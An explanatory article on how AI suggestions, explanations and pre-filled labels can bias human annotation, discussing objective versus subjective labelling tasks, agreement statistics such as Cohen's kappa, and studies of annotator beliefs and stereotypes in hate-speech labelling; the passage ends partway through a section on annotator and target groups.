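# How AI assistance can bias human annotation in objective and subjective labelling tasks

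## How human labels are made and where AI assistance enters

In data annotation, people called annotators or raters label items such as posts, sentences or images according to written instructions. Developers use the labels to train machine-learning models, measure their performance and moderate online posts. Some labelling tasks, such as identifying who is speaking in a video, have an answer that anyone can check, while others, such as deciding whether a post is hateful, require a judgement on which careful people differ.

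Annotators once worked from the item and the instructions alone. Many now see an AI model's output before they decide, such as search results, an explanation or a proposed label. This output can change the label they give, and the change can carry over into models trained on those labels.

### One post, from guidelines to classifier

Suppose a team wants a classifier, a program that sorts posts into "hateful" and "not hateful", and has collected 10,000 posts. One reads, "Another busload of them today. There goes the town."

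*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into four stages, based on 132 publications and ten interviews with people who have worked on annotation teams. The first is task design. The team writes guidelines, which in this case define a hateful post as one that attacks or demeans people because of their ethnicity, nationality or religion. It also decides whether annotators see the post alone or the whole thread, and whether they may answer "can't tell". These choices alter the data. One interviewee, who labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, said they chose longer stretches of text as the unit because that would raise agreement, but this meant that a remark repeated three times counted once.

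Next the team recruits annotators, either experts or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks through online platforms), and collects their labels. Five crowdworkers label the busload post separately. Three answer "hateful" because they take "them" to mean migrants, while two answer "not hateful" because the post names nobody.

The third stage is quality assessment, and a 3–2 split is the kind of thing it turns up. Harvey and colleagues separate several causes that look identical in the data. An annotator may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may not settle the case, or the item may contain too little information. The busload post has at least the last problem, since the passengers could be football supporters. Retraining annotators would do nothing for it, whereas showing them the thread might. (Annotators can also differ in their values, in which case it is open to dispute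 whether the post has one correct label at all.)

In the last step, adjudication, the team settles on a final label, usually by majority vote, so the busload post becomes "hateful". This is now its gold label, which is treated as correct when the dataset is used to train or score a model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reserve "gold" for labels produced by expert consensus or extensive quality control, which the pooled answers of several annotators only approximate. Harvey and colleagues call a majority answer a "silver label". Under either name, later steps treat the majority label as correct. Unless the team also stores the individual votes, the dataset doesn't show whether the annotators split 3–2 on a post or agreed 5–0.

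The team then splits the dataset, say into 8,000 posts for training and 2,000 for testing. If the busload post lands in the training portion, training makes the classifier more likely to answer "hateful" when it meets similar wording. If the post lands in the test portion, the classifier predicts its label without having trained on it, and the team compares the prediction with the gold label. A prediction of "not hateful" counts as a mistake, although two of the five annotators gave that answer. A test score of 90% therefore means that 90% of the predictions match the gold labels, whatever the quality of those labels. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation on annotation bias, points out that when the same type of error occurs in both portions, the classifier learns the error and the performance figures cannot be used to detect it.

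### Random error and systematic bias

An annotator who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, which is as likely to raise a rating as to lower it and is unrelated to other annotators' errors. Systematic bias pushes labels in a consistent direction. If every hateful example in the guidelines contains a slur, annotators may repeatedly miss posts that demean people without using one.

Averaging deals with the first and leaves the second alone. Suppose annotators rate hatefulness from 0 to 100, and write each rating as t + b + e. Here t is the score that the guidelines would give if applied properly, b is a bias that all the annotators share, and e is random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average of n independent ratings is t + b plus a leftover random error with a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 20 and b = −10, going from one rating to 16 cuts the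 random part from 20 points to 5. The average still sits 10 points too low, and the team is now more confident in it. (Biases that differ from annotator to annotator do partly cancel. The shared part does not.)

Majority voting has the same limit, and it also makes errors more frequent when each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right. If five independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But if each is right on only 30% of the posts without slurs, the majority is right on about 16% of them, which is worse than relying on any one annotator.

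Real annotators fall somewhere between these cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), 475 crowdworkers judged, without AI help, whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. Individual ratings matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, and majority votes over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence matched it 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five fully independent raters, each 75.1% accurate, would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, either because those sentences were hard or because the raters shared a faulty way of checking.

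Bias of this sort can arise without prejudiced annotators. In Beck's hate-speech experiments, labels changed depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. Annotators also became slightly less likely to call a post hateful or offensive as the session went on. Adding annotators will not remove that drift if everyone sees the posts in the same order, which is one reason Beck recommends a random order.

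Everything above also assumes that annotators err independently, but they may not. Crowdworkers trade tips on forums, for instance. A machine's suggestion threatens independence more directly, because when it is wrong, everyone who labels the item sees the same wrong answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people's errors were more systematic after a machine's suggestion than when they worked alone. If five annotators all rely on the same suggestion, their votes may carry little more information than a single vote.

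### Cohen's kappa

Teams rarely know the true labels in advance (if they did, they would not need annotators), so most of them judge quality by agreement. Raw agreement is a flattering measure, since two people who answer at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that got the same label from both. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "hateful" answers but handed them out without looking at the posts. Take two annotators and 100 posts:

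| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: hateful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not hateful | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each labels 30% of posts "hateful". By chance, they would both choose "hateful" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of posts and "not hateful" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so the pair achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

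When one label is rare, kappa can fall while raw agreement rises. Suppose two annotators both say "hateful" on 2 posts, both say "not hateful" on 90, and disagree on the other 8, with each calling 4 of them hateful. They agree on 92% of posts, but they would agree on almost 89% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.29. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, when they labelled how research papers report their annotation work. Several of their categories had high percentage agreement but moderate or low values of Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators. Harvey and colleagues also point out that there is no settled threshold for a good score.

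A more basic limit is that kappa measures consistency, not correctness. If the first pair of annotators both saw a model's suggested labels for the 20 posts where they disagreed, and both accepted every suggestion, kappa would rise from 0.52 to 1 whether the model was right or wrong. Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one annotator was originally right on each of those posts, assuming each post has a correct label. If the model were wrong on all 20, kappa would still rise to 1, but both annotators would now be wrong on all of those posts.

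Beck and colleagues note that studies reporting high quality from machine-suggested labels often measured quality by how much annotators agreed, even though the same suggestions may have influenced those annotators. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees knew that annotators can agree and still be wrong, but often felt they had to report high agreement for outsiders to accept their data.

### The forms of assistance

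"AI assistance" covers several quite different things on an annotator's screen. Here they are for the busload post, from least to most leading:

| Form | What the annotator sees |
| --- | --- |
| Search results | Links and snippets from local news about arrivals in the town |
| Selected evidence | A sentence the model picked out of one article, reporting that asylum seekers had reached a local hotel by bus |
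| Explanation | A paragraph arguing that "them" means the asylum seekers and that the post demeans them |
| Suggested label | The word "hateful" next to two empty boxes |
| Pre-filled label | The "hateful" box already ticked |

These forms of assistance are ordered by how much of the judgement the model has already made. With search results and evidence, the model chooses what to look for and what to quote, but the annotator still has to draw the conclusion. An explanation usually reveals the model's answer even if it doesn't state a label. The last two forms are both pre-annotation, in which the annotator accepts or corrects a machine-made label. They differ in whether the box is already ticked. If it is, the model's answer is recorded even when the annotator does nothing.

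In practice, the forms of assistance appear together. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant whose output they could divide roughly into these forms, but whenever it showed evidence, it also showed the search results. Some versions added a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The effects depend on the combination shown and on whether the task has a right answer, so the ranking is not a measured scale of influence.

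Pre-filled labels appeal to teams mainly because they save time. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement? (2025)* describes a system that marks video segments for annotators to check and edit. In a trial with 18 annotators, most worked faster, by a median of 35%.

Models can also affect labels before any annotator opens the task. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) points to automated filters that decide which items people will see, and describes these filters as effectively annotators.

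### Labelling by a model alone

In AI-assisted annotation, a person decides the label of each item after seeing a model's output, and the concern is how that output affects their judgement. When a model labels alone, its answer goes into the dataset without a person deciding on that item, so the team needs to justify doing without human judgement.

Calderon and colleagues propose a test for the second case. It requires at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and compares how closely that person and the model each match the remaining annotators. If the model is statistically ahead of at least half the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost, the team may use it in their place. At least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets they tried. However, the test uses human labels as its reference, so it assumes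 that people produced them independently. If the annotators had worked from the model's suggestions, the test would partly be comparing the model with its own output.

Many projects mix the two arrangements. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, after checking it against 72 tasks that people had labelled and adjudicated. *What Are We Measuring in NLG? (2026)* applied models to 14,171 papers and had gold annotations for 110. *Illusions of the Gold Standard (2026)* tested its model on 125 papers and reported results only for questions where the model's accuracy exceeded 0.75. These human checks estimate how often the model errs but leave most individual errors uncorrected.

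In other workflows, people work more directly with the items. Honnibal's *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (November 2026), a toolmaker's guide, describes one for marking names in text. Several small models label the text first, and an algorithm merges their labels. People then answer yes-or-no questions and review whatever remains uncertain.

Having people review a model's labels is now clearly an ordinary practice in research, but none of the works cited here gives the share of datasets made this way. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describe a shift from people labelling data, to people verifying a model's labels, to models labelling on their own. Their review is thematic and gives no percentages. *Large Language Model Hacking (2025)* examined 93 papers in computational social science and found that many recommend automated annotation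 without rigorous validation, while only 8 argue against it. These recommendations are little evidence of how often people check the output. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation (2026)* describes language models as having transformed how researchers annotate text, and treats them as aids to human expertise.

Poor documentation makes such a count difficult. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 90.4% of annotation tasks had information on how annotators were recruited, but only 34.1% had released guidelines and 18.7% had any information on training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also call for reporting standards for machine annotation that include the model version and the prompts. Even those standards would miss some AI assistance. Two of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees said it was difficult to stop crowdworkers from using language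 models without permission, so a dataset described in good faith as human-labelled may contain assisted labels.

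## What makes a labelling task objective or subjective

A labelling task is objective if each item has a correct label that doesn't depend on who the annotator is. It is subjective if informed, careful annotators can defend different labels for the same item. Uninformed or careless annotators can also disagree on objective tasks, such as counting the chairs in a photograph, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a task is subjective.

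Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*. They define objective tasks as those that rest on concrete features anyone can verify, such as the objects in an image, and subjective tasks as those that require annotators to infer something they cannot observe directly. But a task can require inference and still be objective. For example, a radiologist has to infer a fracture from an X-ray, but whether the bone is broken is a matter of fact.

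### Four causes of disagreement

The annotators may have split 3–2 on the busload post because of carelessness, missing information, unclear instructions or a real difference of judgement. The guidelines are unclear, for instance, about whether complaining about new arrivals counts as demeaning them. The split reflects a real difference of judgement if the annotators saw the whole thread, understood the guidelines in the same way, read carefully, and still disagreed about whether the remark expresses contempt.

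Only that real difference of judgement makes the task subjective. More care, more context or clearer wording would, at least in principle, remove the other disagreements. Other researchers divide the causes differently. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), for example, allows for pure randomness. But the remedy still depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were unclear, this was unfair to the annotators and did not improve the data.

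In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) estimated how common the causes of annotator disagreement are. They took 2,574 tweets about covid-19, US elections and Black Lives Matter that five crowdworkers had disagreed over whether to label offensive. A linguist then chose the most probable cause of the disagreement for each tweet.

| Cause | Tweets | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
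| Subjectivity | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguous language, such as sarcasm or metaphor | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Careless annotation | 12 | 0.5% |

The 66% is probably too high. Sandri and colleagues did not know the annotators' reasons and inferred personal bias largely from whether a tweet was about a divisive topic. A second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa of 0.59), and the disagreement over about 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one cause. The study's classification scheme also has no category for unclear instructions, so disagreements with that cause had to be put in other categories. One of the study's examples of subjectivity is a tweet that uses "bitch" to describe the second wave of the pandemic. The annotators would probably have agreed on it if the guidelines had specified whether swearing at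 nobody in particular counts as offensive. The share for carelessness is tiny partly because the dataset's creators had screened out poor workers.

Asking the annotators themselves is more informative. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* with a dataset of Reddit threads. Three annotators answered a series of questions about what each comment implied, such as whom it was about and whether it was negative. For 47 English comments, they then reviewed their answers alongside the other annotators' choices. They could correct their mistakes, accept that two different answers were both right, or mark a disagreement as a difference of perspective.

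All three annotators originally gave the same answer on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. However, the sample contained only comments on which the annotators already agreed about the basic questions, such as whether the comment was toxic at all, so it left out some of the most contested material.

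A fairly good test of subjectivity is to show annotators the alternative answers and see whether they stand by their own, although some people will give way to a majority. A simpler test is to show the same annotator the same item weeks later. Someone who clicked carelessly will often change their answer, while someone with a settled view should repeat it, as will someone who has consistently misread the instructions. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-technology papers that found only 56 reporting such a measure.

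### Five tasks

Copying an emissions figure from a table in a company report is among the most objective annotation tasks. If the table gives total emissions of 48,200 tonnes for 2024, that is the right answer for every annotator. Annotators can still disagree, because one swaps two digits or another copies the company's direct emissions instead of the total when the instructions say only "emissions". Naming the row and the year in the instructions would resolve the second disagreement, since it comes from unclear wording and not from the annotators' personal values.

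Checking a factual claim is objective when the claim is definite. "The factory closed in 2019" is true or false, and if no record survives, the right label is "not enough evidence". "The factory closed suddenly" is less clear, because two people can agree on the dates but disagree about what counts as sudden. A fact-checking dataset can easily contain both kinds of claim.

Sarcasm is harder to classify as objective or subjective. If the team asks whether the author meant the opposite of what they wrote, there is usually a correct answer, which the author knows. Annotators mostly can't find it out, so they disagree because they lack information. If the team asks instead whether the post comes across as sarcastic, readers can defend different answers. Among comments that all the annotators considered to have a toxic implication, Schouten and colleagues found an average kappa of only 0.19 for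 sarcasm across six languages, ranging from −0.07 in Turkish to 0.46 in Dutch. Either missing information or differing interpretations could explain those figures. The samples were also small, with 19 to 62 comments per language.

Applying a platform's hate-speech rule is an objective task for some posts and a subjective one for others. Annotators are deciding whether a post breaks the rule, not whether it is hateful. Where the rule is explicit, there is a right answer, and an annotator who finds the post harmless can still see that it breaks the rule. Annotators have to use their own judgement when the rule relies on words like "demeaning".

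Labelling whether a post offends you is a subjective task, because the correct answer depends on who is labelling. Annotators can get it wrong only by misclicking, misreading or answering insincerely, and disagreement between two annotators isn't evidence that either has done so.

These cases suggest that whether a task is objective or subjective depends more on the question annotators are asked than on the material they label. The same tweet can be used for a nearly objective task ("does it contain a word on this list?") and for a wholly subjective one. The name of a task can also be misleading. Harvey and colleagues give the example of labelling a person's skin tone in a photograph, which sounds like simple observation but in practice depends partly on who is looking.

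### Difficulty is something else

Difficulty and subjectivity both lower agreement between annotators, so teams often mistake one for the other. A task can be difficult but objective, like reading a smudged nineteenth-century ledger, or easy but subjective, like saying whether a joke offends you. The crowdworkers who checked Gemini's sentences for accuracy, for instance, struggled with questions that mostly had correct answers.

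In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), twenty-four linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks according to whether each sentence expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or appraised a thing. Two students labelled each talk, and they did not reach high agreement. Imamovic and colleagues call the task highly subjective, yet they use one senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences as the gold standard.

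These two positions are hard to reconcile. If the task is subjective, a student who disagrees with the researcher may have an equally good reading, and a score against the gold labels measures closeness to one person's view. If the researcher's labels are correct, the students were making mistakes in a difficult task. None of the students was a native English speaker, so mistakes plausibly explain at least some of the disagreement. More training would probably raise agreement in either case, by making the students better or by teaching them to answer as the researcher does, so a rise in agreement wouldn't show which explanation is right.

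### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

A team with a subjective task has to decide how to handle differences between annotators' judgements. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two options. In descriptive annotation, the team asks annotators for their own judgements and keeps the differences, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, the team tells everyone to apply one definition, written in the guidelines, instead of their own.

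Whether to make a labelling task objective or subjective depends on what the data is for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of a dataset about hatred of sexual minorities. A team building a moderation system would write detailed rules with examples of borderline cases, while a team studying the range of opinion would give annotators a loose definition and ask what they personally consider hateful.

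Disagreement also means different things under the two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, it is a sign that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the team can try to fix either. In descriptive annotation, it may be a difference of opinion that the team wanted to record, or it may be a mistake, and the labels alone don't show which. An agreement score then measures at best how subjective the task is, and a majority vote would discard the information the team set out to collect. Descriptive annotation is expensive to do properly, because representing a population's views on each post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators.

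Röttger and colleagues object most strongly to teams that don't deliberately choose between representing a range of opinion and applying a single standard. If a team leaves this open and gives annotators a vague definition, its labels will do neither.

They illustrated this with an experiment in which they randomly assigned 60 UK annotators from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not, and only the instructions differed. They deliberately chose contentious tweets from an older dataset, in which three annotators had split 2–1 on each tweet, with 100 majorities for each label. Agreement is given below as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

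| Group | Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same question, with only a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group read only a short definition of hate speech, as abuse that targets a protected group or people for belonging to one. Its members agreed with each other no more than the people who were asked for their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. People given a short definition seem to fall back on their own views. Many hate-speech datasets rely on definitions of about that length, so their labels may be more descriptive than their creators intended.

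The prescriptive group's score of 0.78 shows that detailed guidelines can produce high agreement even on contentious posts, but this was one set of guidelines and one set of tweets, so it doesn't show that they usually do. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites research on German hate speech in which agreement stayed low despite detailed guidelines. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets under Twitter's own policy, with three people judging each tweet. They agreed most on extreme hate and only moderately near the boundary. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can reduce subjectivity but never remove it, because no set of guidelines covers every post.

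Annotators also vary in how willing they are to set their views aside. Most crowdworkers interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said they put the instructions first, partly because they needed to get paid. One explained that the people setting the tasks "are not looking for my opinion". Another put personal values above the instructions and accepted that this sometimes caused trouble.

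### What a strict rule does to the choice

If a team writes hate speech guidelines so thorough that annotators nearly always agree, whether a post breaks those guidelines becomes an objective question. Whether the post is hate speech remains subjective, because somebody had to choose the guidelines, and people can reasonably disagree about that choice for the same reasons that they disagree about the posts.

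For example, *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tested AI moderators with two policies. Under the permissive policy, moderators remove a post only if it explicitly dehumanises people on grounds such as race or religion, and leave up slurs used without that intent. Under the restrictive policy, they remove slurs and anything that could be considered disrespectful to any group, regardless of intent, and remove a post when in doubt. The busload post contains no explicit dehumanisation, so it stays up under the permissive policy but almost certainly comes down under the restrictive one. Two annotators following different policies could agree completely about what the author meant and still give opposite labels, each correct under its policy.

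The instruction to remove when in doubt can also raise agreement among annotators without resolving their doubts, because those who are unsure for different reasons all give the same answer.

Definitions of hate speech vary widely across law, research and platform policy, and *xList-Hate* (2026) treats the choice between them as part of designing the classifier. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) argues that a classifier with one fixed boundary is an incomplete solution because each Reddit community has its own rules. People well above the annotators usually choose the definition. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, whose staff labelled images for clients. They found that clients' wishes became instructions and that everyone tended to treat the resulting categories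 as a technical matter. In their view, research on biased labels had paid too much attention to annotators' personal views and too little to the people who instruct them.

So a strict rule mostly moves the subjective choice to whoever writes it. Critics can read a written rule and object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with the private standards of 20 crowdworkers. But one person's view can then affect every label in the dataset. Röttger and colleagues warn that the process of writing rules may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. The choice of annotators matters too, because identity and beliefs also affect how people label hate speech.

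A prescriptive task gives researchers a standard for measuring the effects of AI assistance. If a model's suggestion leads an annotator to change a label to "hateful" when the post clearly isn't hateful under the rule, the new label is an error. If the annotator is reporting their own opinion, the same change might be an error, a change of mind or deference to the model.

### Separating task ambiguity from model error

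When a model's label differs from a person's, researchers usually count it as the model's mistake. Two papers from 2026 examine how much of this disagreement comes from the task itself.

Xu and colleagues used four education datasets with ordered labels, such as rating a sentence's grammar on a four-level scale. A label one step from the gold label counts as a boundary error, and a label two or more steps away as a conceptual error. Two graduate students labelled a sample from each dataset, using the same instructions as the models. The method then compares the students' error rate with the model's. If h is the human rate for one type of error and m is the model's rate, the part that Xu and colleagues attribute to the task is

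task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

and the rest counts as the model's own. With h = 10% and m = 30%, the task accounts for 7.5 percentage points and the model for 22.5.

When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with the much newer GPT-5, accuracy rose on all four datasets. Model-specific errors fell, but task-driven errors changed by less than 1%. They conclude that better models and prompts do little to reduce errors caused by the task's ambiguity.

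That may be true, but the formula would tend to produce this result anyway. If h stays at 10% and a better model cuts m from 30% to 20%, the task-driven part falls only from 7.5 points to 6.7, while the model's part falls from 22.5 to 13.3, regardless of which items the model has stopped getting wrong. The calculation uses total error rates and doesn't account for whether people and models get the same items wrong. If they made identical mistakes on identical items, it would still attribute half of them to the model. It also assumes the gold labels are correct, which is in doubt when a task is subjective, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The other support for their method is that the two students' impressions of which tasks were unclear matched the students' own pattern of errors, which is encouraging but comes from only two people.

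*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares individual texts. It uses yes-or-no labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes, from 14 political science studies, with 100 sampled texts for each. The three researchers labelled every text without discussing it, and 13 language models labelled the same texts with identical instructions. Agreement among the researchers ranged from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric.

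Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering "yes". This is 0 when the models are unanimous, 0.26 when two of 13 dissent, and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks where people agreed more, the average was 0.075 on texts that the three human coders labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the other seven tasks, it was 0.085 and 0.239. The models also disagreed with people more on the texts that divided the coders, and the 165 crowdworkers recruited for the study were more divided on those texts as well.

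People and models therefore tend to disagree about the same texts, which would be surprising if models were just making errors of their own. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the pattern to ambiguity in the texts and the instructions. They tested the role of the instructions by rewriting them for one task, which asked whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. Human agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. The three coders had also written the new instructions, which may have helped them agree, but several models without that advantage also rose to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smaller models got worse. Much of the original disagreement on this task evidently came from unclear instructions.

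This still doesn't separate ambiguity from difficulty, because a text that is merely hard to understand could cause disagreement among people and among models. Models trained on similar material can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label. The results do support using disagreement among models to find items that people should check more closely.

When no instruction settles how to label ambiguous items, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 30 of 100 posts are clearly hateful, 50 clearly are not and 20 could be labelled either way, the share of hateful posts is between 30% and 50%.

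### The argument that objective tasks are safer to assist

There is an intuitive case for worrying less about AI assistance when a task is objective. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each item has a right answer.
2. Annotators can find it.
3. Someone checks the labels against it.
4. Therefore, people correct the AI's errors.

An objective labelling task has a right answer by definition, so that needs no evidence. A team may still need to show that its task is objective, as the example of the factory that closed "suddenly" illustrates.

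Whether annotators can find the right answer depends on who they are and on the time and tools they have. For example, a crowdworker paid per item may not reach an emissions figure on page 140 of a badly scanned report. Studies of unaided accuracy give only partial evidence of whether annotators can find the answer with assistance, because the assistance may show them a wrong answer first.

The assumption that someone checks the labels also needs evidence. Teams rarely know the true labels in advance, so they can compare only part of a dataset with known answers. Eight of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed checked whether a subset of labels seemed right. A reviewer can reject some labels without knowing the correct one, such as "strawberry" for a photograph of a tree. But this kind of inspection catches absurd labels more readily than plausible ones, such as a wrong emissions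 figure copied from the neighbouring row.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the person checking also reaches a view independently of the AI and is willing to overrule it. An annotator who glances at a pre-filled figure and clicks "accept" has formally reviewed the label, but may never have opened the report. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens and whether showing people the source prevents it.

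Whether objective tasks are safer also depends on how AI suggestions affect subjective ones. Subjective tasks have no correct answer to check a suggestion against, so a shift in the labels could easily go unnoticed. But people may be less willing to change their own opinion of an offensive post than a number they would have to look up.

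## Whose judgement a hate-speech label records

Researchers need to know what affects a hate-speech label without AI before they can measure how far an AI suggestion shifts it. The annotator's beliefs, politics and identity all affect the label, as does the group the post is about. The best-known evidence dates from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, so the annotators almost certainly worked without AI.

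### Beliefs count for more than race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies with participants in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five contained swearing but attacked nobody. Five were ordinary posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five, such as "Where is white history month?", were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swearing.

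Participants then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. One measured racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of racial minorities. Others measured traditional values and the belief that hate speech harms the people it targets. The table gives the correlation between some of these characteristics and participants' average ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

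| Posts | Annotator characteristic | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Black | Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Anti-Black | Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Anti-Black | Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| AAE | Racist beliefs | not significant | 0.09 |
| AAE | Conservative politics | not significant | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Swearing | Traditional values | 0.25 | not significant |
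| Swearing | Conservative politics | 0.17 | not significant |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts. This isn't very surprising, since some of the posts express the resentment that the questionnaire measures, and people seldom call a view they share racist. Race itself mattered much less. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants gave them 3.59, while their racism ratings did not differ significantly. (Only about 80 participants were Black, so the study could have missed small differences.)

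The second study was closer to how teams build real datasets. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post got two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with those ratings. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, a clearer result than in the first study. But these AAE posts could also contain swearing or reclaimed slurs, which may explain part of the difference. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did, but they found no such gap in either study.

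### Stereotypes about the people in the post

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) examined what annotators think of the group a post mentions. In the first study, 857 US adults rated how friendly, helpful, violent and intelligent a typical member of each of eight groups is, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals. They then labelled 56 posts, seven for each group, using a short definition of hate speech.

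Participants applied about 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each point higher they rated its intelligence on an eight-point scale. A group rated at the top of the scale would get about 23% more hate labels than one rated at the bottom. Ratings of the group's warmth made no significant difference. The researchers chose posts that had divided earlier annotators, so the effect on clear-cut posts may be smaller.

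In the second study, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used labels that 18 trained research assistants had given to 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. The researchers measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence in a statistical model of Wikipedia text, since nobody had asked the assistants about their own stereotypes. The assistants disagreed more about posts mentioning groups that scored low on either warmth or competence.

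Their majority labels showed the opposite pattern from the first study, with posts about "competent" groups less likely to be labelled hateful. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators look out for the usual targets of hate. A simpler explanation is that real posts about those targets are more often hateful. The first study avoids this problem because everyone in it labelled the same posts.

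In the third study, they trained a classifier on a random 80% of the Gab posts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The classifier made more mistakes on posts about groups with low warmth and competence scores, both labelling harmless posts hateful and missing hateful ones. This result is consistent with the claim in the paper's title but doesn't establish it. The classifier was built on BERT, a language model that had already learned associations from its training text. The gold labels for posts about these groups are also less reliable, because the annotators disagreed more about those posts. Either could cause the extra errors even if the classifier learned nothing from annotators' stereotypes.

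### Annotator and target together

*Annotators with Attitudes* focused on the annotators, while the stereotype studies focused on the groups being discussed. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) considered both, using about 136,000 labels that 8,472 crowdworkers had given to 39,565 posts. For each pairing of annotator group and target group, such as Christian annotators and posts about gay people, it compared the annotator group's labels with everyone else's for the same posts.

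They calculated two figures for each pairing. Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the labels differ. Intensity shows how one-sided those differences are:

intensity = (times the group saw more hate − times it saw less) / (times it saw more + times it saw less)

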